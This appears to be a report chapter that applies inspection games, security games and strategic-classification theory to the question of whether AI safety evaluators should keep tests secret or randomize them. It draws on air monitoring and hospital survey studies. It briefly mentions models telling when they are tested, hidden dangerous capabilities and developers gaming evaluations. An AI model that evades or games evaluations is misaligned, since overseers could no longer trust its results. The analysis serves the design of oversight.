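Real inspectors often have a fixed number of visits to spread over a year or a treaty period. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND Corporation, studied this problem. One of its examples was a ban on nuclear tests, under which inspectors could investigate only some of the seismic events that might have been explosions. The problem is hard because the inspected party can also count the visits and knows when the inspector has none left.

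Suppose an institute can run only one thorough test across a developer's next two model releases. As before, the developer gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 if caught. If the institute tests the first release, the developer can safely violate on the second. If it doesn't, the developer knows the second will be tested and complies. When the institute tests the first release with probability p, a developer who violates immediately expects 1 − 5p. One who waits expects p, because it can gain 1 only if the institute has already used its test. These expected values are equal when p is one sixth. If the institute announces a probability just above that, the developer complies on the first release and violates on the second only if the first was tested, which happens about a sixth of the time.

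Von Stengel's formulas extend this to longer periods. With three tests over twelve releases, the institute should test the first release with a probability of about 0.16 and adjust the probability after each release. It then has a 22% chance of running out of tests with at least one release still to come, in which case the developer will violate. The best probability depends on the penalty and on the numbers of tests and releases remaining, but not on how many violations the developer plans or has already got away with, so an inspector can use the formulas without knowing what it has missed.

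An institute with a more flexible budget can close the gap at the end by drawing separately for each of the twelve releases, with a probability just above 0.2 each time. It will run about 2.4 tests on average, and the developer will never reach a release that it knows won't be tested. But about one time in five, the institute would need more than three tests. It would have to be able to find the extra staff, and the developer would have to believe that it could.

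### Security games

Evaluators also have to choose which areas to test. A security game models this kind of choice. A defender announces the odds of protecting each of several targets, and an attacker who knows these odds then chooses where to strike. Researchers often call it a Stackelberg security game, after an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first.

Suppose a criminal could gain 3 from a flaw in a model's safeguards against cyberattacks and 1 from a flaw in its safeguards against fraud. The evaluator has one team, which can find and fix the flaws in one area before release. If the team always works on cyberattacks, the criminal turns to fraud and gains 1. If the team works on cyberattacks with probability c and on fraud otherwise, the criminal can expect 3(1 − c) from cyberattacks and c from fraud. These are equal when c = 0.75, and then the criminal can expect only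 0.75 from either.

Randomizing helps only if the odds are right. If the team tossed a fair coin, the criminal would choose cyberattacks and expect to gain 1.5, which is worse for the evaluator than guarding against cyberattacks every time. The best odds can also leave some areas unprotected. If a flaw in a third area were worth 0.5 to the criminal, the evaluator should spend none of the team's time there, because even unprotected it would be less attractive to the criminal than the other two.

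Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this method since August 2007 to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and since that November to assign dog patrols to terminals. Previously, they had alternated checkpoints, so that one open one day was closed the next, and an attacker could have worked out the pattern by watching for a few days. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes the software they now use. It starts from estimates of how much damage an attacker could do by each route and how likely a checkpoint is to stop the attack. It then calculates the best odds for each combination of checkpoints and draws one at random using those odds. In one illustration with two checkpoints and three roads, it might choose the two most valuable roads together 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. Officers can override the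 result, but the software warns them if their changes would undermine the odds.

The evidence that this made the airport safer is weak. In simulations, three dog teams placed with the weighted odds did better than six placed with equal odds, but the simulations measured success by the same estimated payoffs the software was designed to maximize. Police made several arrests at the checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment and that the schedule may not have caused the arrests.

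*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using security games to assign AI evaluators. In its example, an auditing organization has a limited number of human experts and weaker language models to divide among fields such as coding, medicine and law. A model may make more errors in coding, but its errors in medicine could do more harm. The game would set the odds of sending each kind of evaluator to each field, and the evaluators would then use ordinary methods such as red-teaming. The organization could repeat the process after release.

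No experiment has tested the proposal, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. An airport has a fixed list of terminals, but the tasks people give a language model are open-ended and often combine several fields. Nobody has a good way to quantify rare but catastrophic failures, and records of past attacks on models are too sparse to show what attackers want. Different kinds of reviewers also make different kinds of mistakes. Without reasonable estimates of these quantities, the calculated odds could be as badly weighted as those of the coin toss.

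### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

In both kinds of game, an evaluator should publish the odds and hide the draw. The draw must stay hidden because a developer who knows that the institute will skip the next release can violate without risk. In the inspection game, the odds should be public because they deter a developer only if the developer knows them. An institute that secretly tests 21% of releases pays for all those tests, but a developer who guesses 10% will violate anyway.

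In the game with two targets, publishing the odds neither helps nor hurts the evaluator. At the evaluator's best odds, the criminal can expect 0.75 from either area, so knowing the odds does not help the criminal choose. Publishing them does not deter the criminal either, because the criminal's gain is the evaluator's loss and the game has no penalty.

Publishing the odds also removes the risk that they will leak. The airport software assumes that attackers have watched the checkpoints long enough to learn the odds, and it produces the best schedule available under that assumption. Kim and colleagues defend the same assumption when discussing audits of training data. They doubt that an attacker would see the whole auditing policy, but they expect that a policy that holds up when attackers know part of it will hold up when they know less.

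An evaluator might do better by hiding the odds too, most obviously when its budget is too small to reach the threshold. Suppose an institute oversees 100 developers and can test only ten. All 100 will violate if it announces odds of 0.1 for everyone, but all will comply if it says nothing and they believe the odds are 0.3. This depends on the developers overestimating the odds, and they will discover their mistake when they compare notes and find that only ten were tested. Uncertainty itself does not deter a developer who simply weighs expected gains and losses. If it thinks the odds are equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, it will act as though they were 0.2.

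The institute can do better without relying on anyone being mistaken. It can name 49 developers and announce that it will test ten of them, chosen at random. Each of the 49 then has a chance of just over 0.2 of being tested, so they comply and the other 51 violate. Under the payoffs used earlier, the total loss falls from 910 to 520. A safety institute would find this policy uncomfortable to defend in public, and one that could not defend it might prefer to keep its odds secret and hope that developers overestimate them.

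A second reason to hide the odds is that an evaluator may have the payoffs wrong. If some developers would gain 2 from a violation instead of 1, deterring them takes odds of one third, and they would know from announced odds of 0.21 that violating is worthwhile. Hiding the odds would leave them unsure, though setting higher odds would be a more reliable remedy if the evaluator has the capacity. The odds can also reveal sensitive judgments. If a list showed that evaluators spend most of their time on one kind of cyberattack, criminals could learn from it where the experts think models are weakest. Some of the inputs to the airport's calculation were secret for similar reasons. Pita and colleagues call the number of attacker types in it secure information, although elsewhere in the paper they give the number for the dog patrols as four.

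None of this settles whether an evaluator should hide its test items. Random airport patrols work even though everyone knows where the terminals are, because that knowledge does not help an attacker get past a dog. Similarly, an evaluator could publish every question it might ask and hide only which ones it will use. That would work if preparing for all the questions took as much effort as making the model safe. But a developer can easily train a model on ten thousand published answers, and an unsafe model may then pass whichever questions the evaluator draws. The case for hiding items therefore rests on the evidence that developers and models can game known questions, not on inspection theory.

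### When the assumptions fail

The figure of 0.2 came from a penalty four times the size of the gain and a test that never misses a violation. If G is the developer's gain from an undetected violation, L its loss from a detected one, and d the chance that a test detects a violation, the lowest odds that deter a developer are

p = G / (d × (G + L))

The required odds rise quickly as the penalty shrinks or the test gets worse. With a gain of 1:

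| Loss if detected | Chance that a test detects a violation | Lowest odds that deter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 (test every time) |
| 4 | 15% | None |

AI evaluators may be in the lower half of this table. The UK institute wrote in 2024 that release decisions were not its responsibility, so any penalty for a bad result had to come from elsewhere, such as the developer's own safety plan or bad publicity. Without a penalty, a developer has nothing to lose by violating, however often the institute tests. Evaluators also rarely know how often their tests miss a real problem. If a test misses more than four in five violations, even testing every release would not deter a developer who faces a penalty of 4.

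False alarms also weaken deterrence because they penalize developers who comply. Suppose the institute tests every release, one test in ten wrongly accuses a complying developer, and that developer loses 2 clearing its name. By a condition Avenhaus derives, the test must then detect at least 24% of real violations to deter them, up from 20% without false alarms. The increase is small because false alarms are rare in this example. If half of the tests gave false alarms, the test would have to detect 40%.

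An inspector also needs an instrument that the inspected party cannot tamper with. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examines China's automation of its air pollution monitors, which was meant to counter suspected tampering by local officials. In comparisons just before and just after automation, at 654 points where a city made the change, the reported concentration of coarse particles immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. More frequent readings from the old monitors would not have exposed the gap. An AI evaluator who tests a model through the developer's servers similarly has to trust the developer to provide the same model that the public will get.

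Finally, the theory assumes an opponent who knows the odds and responds to them. A company deciding where to spend its safety budget may come close to this, but many flaws in AI models are accidents. Kim and colleagues allow the attacker in their game to represent uncertainty about where failures will occur, which amounts to preparing for the worst case. But if evaluators know roughly how often accidents happen in each field, they don't need to randomize between fields. They should spend their time wherever it prevents the most harm, and they can do so openly. A model could itself be the opponent, but only if it can tell when it is being tested.

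### Announced air monitoring in the United States

Inspectors in other fields have tried both announced and unannounced visits, so there is some evidence about how much surprise matters. The clearest case of gaming comes from American air pollution monitoring. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust, and a county that exceeds the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money. Many monitors collect particles on filters that staff have to place and retrieve by hand. To save money, the EPA lets many sites sample only one day in six, and it publishes each year's dates in advance.

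Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on monitored days with pollution on the other five days of the six-day monitoring cycle. Across 1,193 sites, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Weekly routines cannot explain this gap, because the monitored day falls on a different day of the week each cycle.

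Zou made several comparisons to check that monitoring caused the gap. There was no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the same six-day calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. At 490 sites where the monitor was eventually retired, a gap of about 2% closed afterward, mainly because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. Somebody had apparently been cutting pollution on those days and stopped once the monitor was gone.

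The gap was much larger when a county was at risk of exceeding the annual limit for fine particles. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's level had been above that limit, and disappeared when the level had been well below it. Local governments appear to have been involved. Many issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day than on an unmonitored day. Zou estimates that the wish to avoid a bad reading influenced about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Counties with large gaps also tended to have many wood-product manufacturers, which usually run well below capacity and can probably shift their work by a day more easily than a power plant can.

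Zou's results are evidence for hiding the draw, but they are little evidence about hiding the odds, because the EPA published the dates themselves. Anyone who knew only that each day had a one-in-six chance of being monitored could not have known which days to clean up the air. Zou considers a random schedule but sees two practical obstacles. Field staff need notice to handle the filters, and if the EPA gave local agencies the dates in advance, polluters might learn them too. There were signs that local governments had already helped to game the existing schedule. Another solution is to monitor more often. At sites that took samples one day in three, the gap was under 0.3% and could have been due to chance, although Zou did find gaming at such sites when they were far from a daily monitor.

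Hiding a random schedule might not have been enough by itself, because it does not help if the people who run a monitor can turn it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns, in which a monitor stops recording at convenient times. They found clusters of monitors with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

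### Unannounced visits to Danish hospitals

A Danish experiment found no such advantage in surprise. Denmark used to send surveyors to each public hospital every three years, on dates set in advance, to check it against national quality standards. Critics of announced visits in various countries argue that hospitals put on a show for the surveyors. Danish doctors complained instead that preparing for a visit took time away from patients and that the program created too much paperwork, so in 2014 the agency in charge decided to investigate unannounced visits. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 12 hospitals to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. To preserve the surprise, they gave every hospital a date for a meeting with its managers and let it assume that the surveyors would come two days earlier. The surveyors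 visited the unannounced group about three months before that.

The surveyors made 16,202 assessments using 113 indicators of quality, such as whether staff identified patients correctly. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0% of assessments on unannounced visits and 96.5% on announced ones. Compliance was an estimated 0.6 percentage points lower on unannounced visits, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The difference was also not significant for the standards most critical to patient safety.

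The trial rules out the five-percentage-point difference that Ehlers and colleagues designed it to detect, but not a smaller one that might still matter. Inspectors found a shortfall in only 3.5% of assessments on announced visits. If the rate were 2.5 percentage points higher on unannounced visits, they would be finding about 70% more problems. Results from departments of the same hospital were also much more alike than the researchers had assumed, which made the estimate less precise than they had hoped.

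Ehlers and colleagues also note that managers expecting an announced visit had no formal incentive to prepare, because participation was voluntary and the researchers had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect any hospital's accreditation. They add that some managers may have chosen not to prepare because they resented the paperwork. Such resentment was common at the time. *Attitudes towards accreditation among hospital employees in Denmark* (2017) reports that negative attitudes led the government to abolish accreditation in 2015. If hospitals in the announced group did not prepare, the trial compared two groups of hospitals in their ordinary state, so it is not surprising that it found little difference between them. However, an earlier pilot study in two Australian programs, which Ehlers and colleagues cite, suggested that more organizations would fail if they had only short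 notice.

The American and Danish results probably differ mainly because the stakes were different. Within the American data, there was no gap between monitored and unmonitored days where the air was far below the legal limit or the pollutant had no limit. The Danish hospitals resembled those places, since compliance was high and there was no penalty for falling short. Factories and cities could also change their behavior faster than hospitals. A factory can put off some work until tomorrow and a city can ask people to leave their cars at home, but a hospital cannot retrain its staff the day before a visit. Hospital managers with several months' notice could have done more if they had thought it worth the trouble. Zou could also detect much smaller effects with 13 years of satellite data.

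The Danish trial did not test deterrence. The hospitals in the unannounced group did not know that a surprise visit was possible, so they could not have improved their everyday care to prepare for one. Under a permanent system with published odds, they would have known, and some might have kept their standards up all year. If they had, surprise visits would again find few problems, and comparing what surveyors found on each kind of visit would not show the benefit. To measure it, researchers would have to announce different odds to different groups and compare how all of them behaved, using a measure that does not depend on the inspections, as Zou did with satellites.

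When a test result can delay a release, AI developers have more in common with the American counties than with the Danish hospitals. They can also adjust quickly, such as by submitting a different version of a model, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. An evaluator whose results could delay a release should expect gaming if it reveals in advance which tests it has drawn. Surprise probably makes much less difference when nothing depends on the results, so an evaluator who finds no gap between announced and surprise tests under those conditions should not assume there would be none at higher stakes.

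## How a withheld test changes what developers train for

The developer in an inspection game decides only whether to keep a promise, but a real developer also decides how to divide limited training effort among the many things a model should do well or safely. A test influences that division. Announcing the test encourages developers to train for the abilities on its list, while withholding it encourages them to train for whatever they think might be on it, which may cover more than the evaluator has thought of. Economists and computer scientists have studied this effect in exams, hospital ratings and bank loans, and in some of their models people do better when they know the rules.

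### A game with a secret list of tasks

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model the choice as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The game starts from a task universe, a finite list of every task that matters to society. A task is anything that gives a model a score, from a single prompt to a whole dataset. Each task f has a weight μ(f), its social relevance, and the weights add up to 1. The evaluator wants the model θ to have the highest possible weighted average score:

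u(θ) = Σ μ(f) × f(θ)

The evaluator and the developer each know only some of the possible tasks, and the developer may know of some that the evaluator has missed, such as safety measures it uses privately. The evaluator first announces how it will select tasks and turn the results into a reward. The developer then trains a model, and the evaluator selects the tasks and publishes the score.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer trains only for that list. Truong and colleagues prove that no incomplete list can guarantee the best outcome. For any model that does not get the top score on the published tasks, there could be an important unpublished task at which it excels. Society would then be better off with that model, but the developer would have no reason to build it. This is a worst-case result, and a published list does little harm if the skills it tests carry over to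 everything else.

If the evaluator keeps its list secret and draws one task from it at random, the developer's expected score is an average over all the tasks the developer can think of, weighted by how likely it thinks each is to come up. The developer therefore trains for that average, which can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of.

In an invented example that shows the size of the effect, cyberattacks and manipulation of users are equally important, but the evaluator has tests only for cyberattacks. A model's safety score in each area is the square root of the share of training effort the developer spends there, so the first hours of work in an area help most.

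| Chance of each test, as the developer sees it | Effort on cyberattacks | Cyberattack score | Manipulation score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks 100% (published list) | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cyberattacks 80%, manipulation 20% | 94% | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Each 50% | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The improvement comes from hiding the list of tests, not from drawing from it at random. A developer who knew that the evaluator had only cyberattack tests would ignore manipulation, however randomly the evaluator chose among them. If a developer cares only about its expected score, one random draw from a known list gives it the same incentive as an average over the whole list. Drawing at random does spare the evaluator from running every test. But the extra breadth in training depends on the developer being unsure of the test distribution, which an inspector usually does better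 to publish.

### How much the theory guarantees

Truong and colleagues put a limit on the loss, meaning the gap between the best average score any model could achieve and the average that the developer's model achieves:

loss ≤ 4B × TV

B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. TV is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs about which tasks will be tested and the tasks' social relevance. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each task. The distance is 0 if the developer expects tasks in exact proportion to their social relevance, and 1 if it expects only irrelevant tasks.

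An average score cannot fall by more than B if no individual score can, so the bound gives no information once the distance reaches one quarter. A developer can pass that point by misjudging only a few harms. If ten harms are equally important and the developer thinks the evaluator tests for eight of them, the distance is 0.2 and the bound is 0.8B. If it thinks the evaluator tests for seven, the distance is 0.3 and the bound is 1.2B. Tightening one step of the proof halves the bound to 2B times the distance, but this still gives no information at distances of one half or more.

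The incentive can still work when the bound is useless. In the middle row of the example, the distance is 0.3, so the bound does not rule out a total loss, but the average is only 0.10 below the best possible.

The game's assumptions are a bigger limitation. A secret test gives the developer no reason to prepare for a harm it has not thought of. The game also treats every higher score as a real improvement, which excludes memorization and the other kinds of gaming described earlier. Finally, it assumes that the developer wants a high score, but on a test of dangerous capability the developer wants a low one. The same uncertainty could then lead it either to remove dangerous abilities from more areas or to hide them in more areas, and the score alone would not show which it had done.

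### What repeated tests teach the developer

A score based on one task is very noisy. If the evaluator draws k tasks from a long list, the variance of the average score is about σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's scores across tasks. But the developer in this game sees the tasks after each round, so it also learns more about the list when the evaluator draws more tasks.

Truong and colleagues consider a developer whose beliefs initially match social relevance and who updates them after every round. Once the developer has seen m tasks from a universe of N, the loss is at most 4B × m/(m + N). With 400 tasks in the universe, this limit passes B after 133 tasks. An evaluator who used ten tasks per round would reach that point in the fourteenth round.

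The loss grows only if the evaluator's task list doesn't reflect what society needs. If the draws did reflect those needs, the developer would be learning what it ought to train for. The remedy is to add the missing tasks. In each round of the game, the evaluator discovers a gap and shifts a fraction ρ of the test's weight toward that task and similar ones. The largest gaps are the most likely to be discovered. Truong and colleagues suggest that real evaluators could find gaps through user reports of failures, coverage audits, and checks on whether model rankings depend on the choice of tasks.

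At a correction rate ρ of 0.1, the original imbalance halves in about seven rounds, and at 0.2 in just over three. Correction also makes some of what the developer has learned obsolete. The loss may not disappear, because each correction can itself be lopsided.

The evaluator now has to choose k. Truong and colleagues add the variance of the score to a simplified limit on the long-run loss:

L(k) = σ²/k + k/(ρN + k)

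This total is lowest at

k* = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ)

With 400 tasks and σ = 0.5, the largest standard deviation that scores between 0 and 1 can have, a correction rate of 0.1 makes ρN equal to 40. The best number of tasks to reveal in each round is then 20/(6.32 − 0.5), or about 3.4. At a rate of 0.2 it is 40/(8.94 − 0.5), or about 4.7, so an evaluator who corrects its list faster can reveal more of it. At the slower rate, the total loss is about 0.15 with three or four tasks, 0.27 with one and 0.35 with twenty.

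Four questions are too few to decide a release. An average over 3.4 tasks has a standard error of 0.27, more than a quarter of the whole scale. The advice is more reasonable if each task is a dataset with hundreds of questions. The formula also gives one unit of variance the same weight as one unit of lost social value, a convenient choice that the theory doesn't require. In Truong and colleagues' simulations with σ set to √2, the formula gave 9.7 tasks at a correction rate of 0.01 and 11.5 at a rate of 0.1, but the best numbers were 3 and 34. At the faster rate, many values of k did almost as well as the best one. Even so, the formula is more useful for deciding whether to raise or lower k than for choosing its value.

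Truong and colleagues built their semisynthetic simulations from the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much each question depends on eight underlying skills, and used 400 tasks as the full set of possible tasks. The evaluator knew about only four of the skills, and therefore about only 90 of the tasks, while the developer had a fixed capacity to divide among all eight skills.

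Publishing more tasks did not get the developer to train the other four skills. When the evaluator kept its tasks secret, a developer who knew of all eight skills came close to the best possible result, provided it could practice on enough tasks of its own. Secrecy helped less when the developer knew of fewer skills. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With correction, the loss rose at first and then fell. Using many tasks and updating the list slowly gave the worst results, and Truong and colleagues note that many benchmarks do this. HELM, for example, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

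Only the link between questions and skills comes from real data. The developer's beliefs, its training budget and the evaluator's corrections are simulated, and the simulated developer responds to incentives exactly as the theory assumes. The results support the mathematics, but they are not evidence that any company has broadened its training because a test was secret.

### When announcing the test produces more effort

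In the example with two areas, even a little work on manipulation paid off. But if safety work is expensive and the reward for it is small, secrecy can lead a developer to do none. Lazear (2006) made this argument about school exams in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, using speeding drivers as a metaphor.

Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and a driver gains $1 for each mile of speeding. If the police hide, each mile of speeding carries a one-in-ten chance of a fine.

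| Fine for each watched mile | Police hide their positions | Police announce their positions |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Driver speeds on all 100 miles | Driver obeys on 10 miles |
| $20 | Driver obeys on all 100 miles | Driver obeys on 10 miles |

With the smaller fine, hiding the positions leaves an expected penalty of 50 cents a mile, which is not enough to slow the driver anywhere. Announcing them concentrates the penalty at those positions, where it is then large enough to slow the driver. With the larger fine, the expected penalty when the positions are hidden is $2 a mile, which is enough to slow the driver along the whole road. Lazear concludes that schools should tell students exactly what an exam requires if those students find learning hard. A student who learns easily is more like the driver facing the larger fine, and will study the whole subject if any of it might come up.

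AI evaluators can often threaten only a small fine, so a developer may ignore a secret test that covers a hundred kinds of harm. It might still meet a short published list of requirements, because each requirement would account for more of the reward. But by publishing the list, the evaluator gives up on everything outside it. Whether secrecy or publication works better also depends on the developer and the harm. Training a model to refuse obvious requests for help with weapons costs far less than making it resist every jailbreak, so an evaluator might keep the details of the first test vague and spell out what the second requires.

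### Hidden weights and developers who dislike risk

The idea that a secret exam makes people study everything is old. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces it to Jeremy Bentham, who in 1830 recommended keeping civil service candidates uncertain about what their tests would cover. The paper also cites a 2004 proposal by Bevan and Hood to make assessments of English hospitals more random, after hospitals had gamed published targets.

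In Ederer and colleagues' own model, an employer pays a worker for two tasks. The worker finds one of them easier, but the employer does not know which. The employer's benefit is

(δ × lesser effort + greater effort) / (δ + 1)

where δ is at least 1. The larger δ is, the more the neglected task matters. This suits many safety problems better than the simple average in Truong and colleagues' game, because an attacker can choose whichever area the developer has neglected.

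If the employer publishes a fixed rate of pay for each task, the worker will put all their effort into the easier task unless the rates exactly offset the difference in difficulty. Ederer and colleagues prove that even a menu of such contracts cannot get both kinds of worker to do some of each task. The employer can do better by announcing two pay formulas, each favoring a different task, and choosing between them with a fair coin. A worker who dislikes risk will then divide their effort more evenly to insure against the coin flip.

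In the simplest version, the coin decides which one of the two tasks the employer will pay for. As long as the worker does some of both, the difference between its efforts on them is

e₁ − e₂ = ln λ / (rβ)

Here λ is how many times as burdensome the disliked task is, r measures how much the worker dislikes risk, and β is the rate of pay. Raising λ from 1.2 to 2 raises ln λ from 0.18 to 0.69, which makes the gap almost four times as wide. The gap also widens as r falls, until the worker drops the disliked task altogether.

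This insurance costs the employer money, because the worker has to be compensated for bearing the risk. Ederer and colleagues find that published pay is better if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if the employer does not much need both tasks done. The coin is more likely to be better when the worker has only a weak preference and strongly dislikes risk, and the employer badly needs both tasks done.

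This employer hides much less than the evaluator in Truong and colleagues' game. The worker knows both formulas and the odds, and only the draw is secret. That is enough to change the behavior of someone who dislikes risk. But a developer who cares only about its average result would respond as if the evaluator had published the average of the two formulas. To change that developer's behavior, the evaluator would also have to hide the test distribution.

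AI companies probably differ in how much they fear an unlucky draw. A company has good reason to fear one if its main product depends on passing a single safety test, but less reason if it can submit 27 versions of a model, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, and risk making one of them narrow. Limiting the number of attempts would therefore make random weights more effective.

An evaluator can sometimes remove the reward for narrow preparation without hiding anything, by giving every model the same practice before the test. In the game that Chen and colleagues study, this leads to a single equilibrium, in which models are ranked by their underlying quality. But the method is unsuitable for tests of behavior.

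### Harm from hidden pass rules

Some of the strongest arguments for telling people the rules come from strategic classification, a branch of machine learning that studies people who change their details to get a favorable decision. The usual example is a bank that approves loans by formula. Applicants may open extra credit cards to improve their rating, even though this does not make them more likely to repay. A bank that expects this can raise its pass mark so that only creditworthy applicants can reach it. But those applicants then have to improve their ratings too, and they need to know by how much.

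*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens if the bank raises the pass mark and keeps it secret. In the simplest case, applicants' ratings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Anyone above 0 is creditworthy, and applicants find it worthwhile to raise their ratings by up to 2 points to pass. The bank therefore sets the pass mark at 2. If it publishes this number, the creditworthy applicants pass and the others fail.

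If applicants have to infer the pass mark from their friends' results and guess 1.9, almost every creditworthy applicant fails, and the bank wrongly rejects 48% of all applicants. If they guess 2.1, it wrongly rejects only 4%. Guessing slightly too low is far worse than guessing slightly too high because so many applicants raise their ratings to exactly the mark they guessed and stop.

Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the increase in the bank's error rate when it hides the rule. They prove that the price is positive whenever the share of applicants whose result changes is more than twice the error rate under the open rule. In their simulation of the simple case, the price was about 50 percentage points when applicants saw only a few other people's results and about 30 points when they saw a hundred. With details from 20,222 real loan applications, it fell from about 9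 points to 4 as applicants saw more results. When applicants saw few, roughly half of the creditworthy ones were denied a loan they would have received under an open rule. Secrecy did the most harm to people with few connections on the lending site, because they had fewer results to learn from.

Ghalme and colleagues found cases where hiding the rule reduced errors. Hiding it causes harm in the main example because the bank chose a pass mark for informed applicants and then did not inform them. The bank could choose a better pass mark if it could predict applicants' guesses, but it usually can't, and the problem may persist when decisions repeat. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who respond to a weighted average of past rules because the current one is secret. Secrecy can multiply the limit on the decision-maker's total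 mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ describes the weighting of past rules. If γ is 0.9, the limit is ten times as high.

In their paper on private benchmarks, Truong and colleagues review this literature and conclude that most models favor some secrecy or randomness. They cite a 2020 result by Braverman and Garg that a decision rule must be partly random to achieve the best balance between accuracy and the effort people put into influencing its decisions. They add that the case for transparency depends on whether people are gaming the rule or improving. The loan applicants do not fit this division neatly. They are only polishing their ratings, but publishing the rule still helps because the bank has made polishing necessary even for people who deserve a loan.

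A safety test can create the same problem. Suppose an evaluator wants models to refuse dangerous requests, but its scoring program counts only refusals that also tell the user where to find help. A safe model could fail because its refusals leave out that one sentence. Publishing the requirement would prevent this without revealing any prompts. A developer who has to guess the pass mark may also stop work just short of it.

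### Developers who improve instead of gaming

Preparation can also change the property the evaluator cares about. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, study an evaluator who publishes a scoring formula, observes how people respond, and regularly updates the formula using their later results. In their example, a university finds that students with good school grades do well, and so do students whose parents drive an expensive make of car. The university cannot tell from past data which one matters. If it rewards grades, applicants study harder and later do better. If it rewards cars, families rent expensive ones for the visit and the students do no better, so the next formula gives cars less weight. Under the paper's assumptions, the evaluator eventually learns which qualities matter, and applicants have an incentive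 to improve them.

The evaluator learns from people's efforts only because it publishes the formula. An AI evaluator could similarly announce that it will reward a certain kind of training, then check whether models trained that way cause fewer incidents after release. But Bechavod and colleagues explicitly exclude cheating, such as raising an exam score without learning the subject, and training a model on the test's answer key is this kind of cheating. Their argument therefore supports publishing what an evaluator values, but not the test items. It also requires good data on later outcomes, which evaluators rarely have for uncommon, catastrophic harms.

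Hiding a scoring rule can misdirect people who are genuinely trying to improve. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models groups of people who each infer a secret rule from their own peers' results. Even if the evaluator chooses the rule that produces the most improvement overall, one group's true quality can get worse, because its members see only part of the rule and work on the wrong things. This cannot happen under some conditions, such as when improving takes each group about the same effort. In AI, a new company with no contacts at other developers and no evaluation history would be the most likely to misread a secret test.

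Evaluators can also release information in stages. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes a model in which the evaluator gradually reveals parts of its rule, enough for qualified people to pass but too little for unqualified people to game it. A safety institute could publish its general requirements first, explain particular failures to a developer after testing, and use new items for the retest.

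### What to tell a developer before a safety test

An evaluator should keep the items secret before a test if training on them could raise a model's score without making the model safer. None of the arguments for openness in economics or strategic classification depends on revealing the items. The evaluator should publish the pass mark and the required answer format unless knowing them makes the test easier to game, because a developer with a safe model may fail if it has to guess them.

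Whether to publish the areas a test covers depends partly on who knows more about the risks. If the evaluator has discovered a new kind of harm, it should tell developers, because they won't prepare for something they have never considered. If developers know more, a complete list gives them a reason to neglect every harm the evaluator missed. Most evaluators are probably in both positions at once, so they could name the areas they know about and announce that a fifth of the test will come from unnamed areas. In the earlier example, a one-in-five chance of a manipulation test raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.61.

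Leaving some test areas unnamed encourages broad preparation if failing the test would be worse for a developer than doing the safety work in every area. Otherwise, a short, complete list of requirements will probably achieve more. An evaluator testing behavior could name the area but not the type of scenario, for example by announcing that it tests for sabotage without mentioning that the scenarios involve software repair.

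The evaluator also has to keep its word about the unnamed fifth. If every test comes from the published areas, developers will notice within a few rounds and stop preparing for anything else. The evaluator therefore has to keep writing tests for harms that were not on its previous list, and finding those harms may be harder than keeping the tests secret.

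## How secret tests leak and how they are protected

The third premise of the argument for secret, randomized testing is that an evaluator can keep a test secret for long enough. Every use of a test risks exposing it, because the model has to receive the questions and its developer usually controls the computers it runs on. A test can also leak through the scores an evaluator reports, through people who have seen the questions, and through models that search for the answers. Most defenses protect against only one of these kinds of leak.

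### Prompts sent to the developer

Outside evaluators usually reach a commercial model through its developer's API, the interface that customers' programs use to send prompts, so the developer could store every test question. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to store nothing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, write that it is unclear whether outside evaluators get this option or could verify that a developer keeps the promise. Most outside evaluations are voluntary for the developer, so an evaluator who demands stronger guarantees may lose access to the model.

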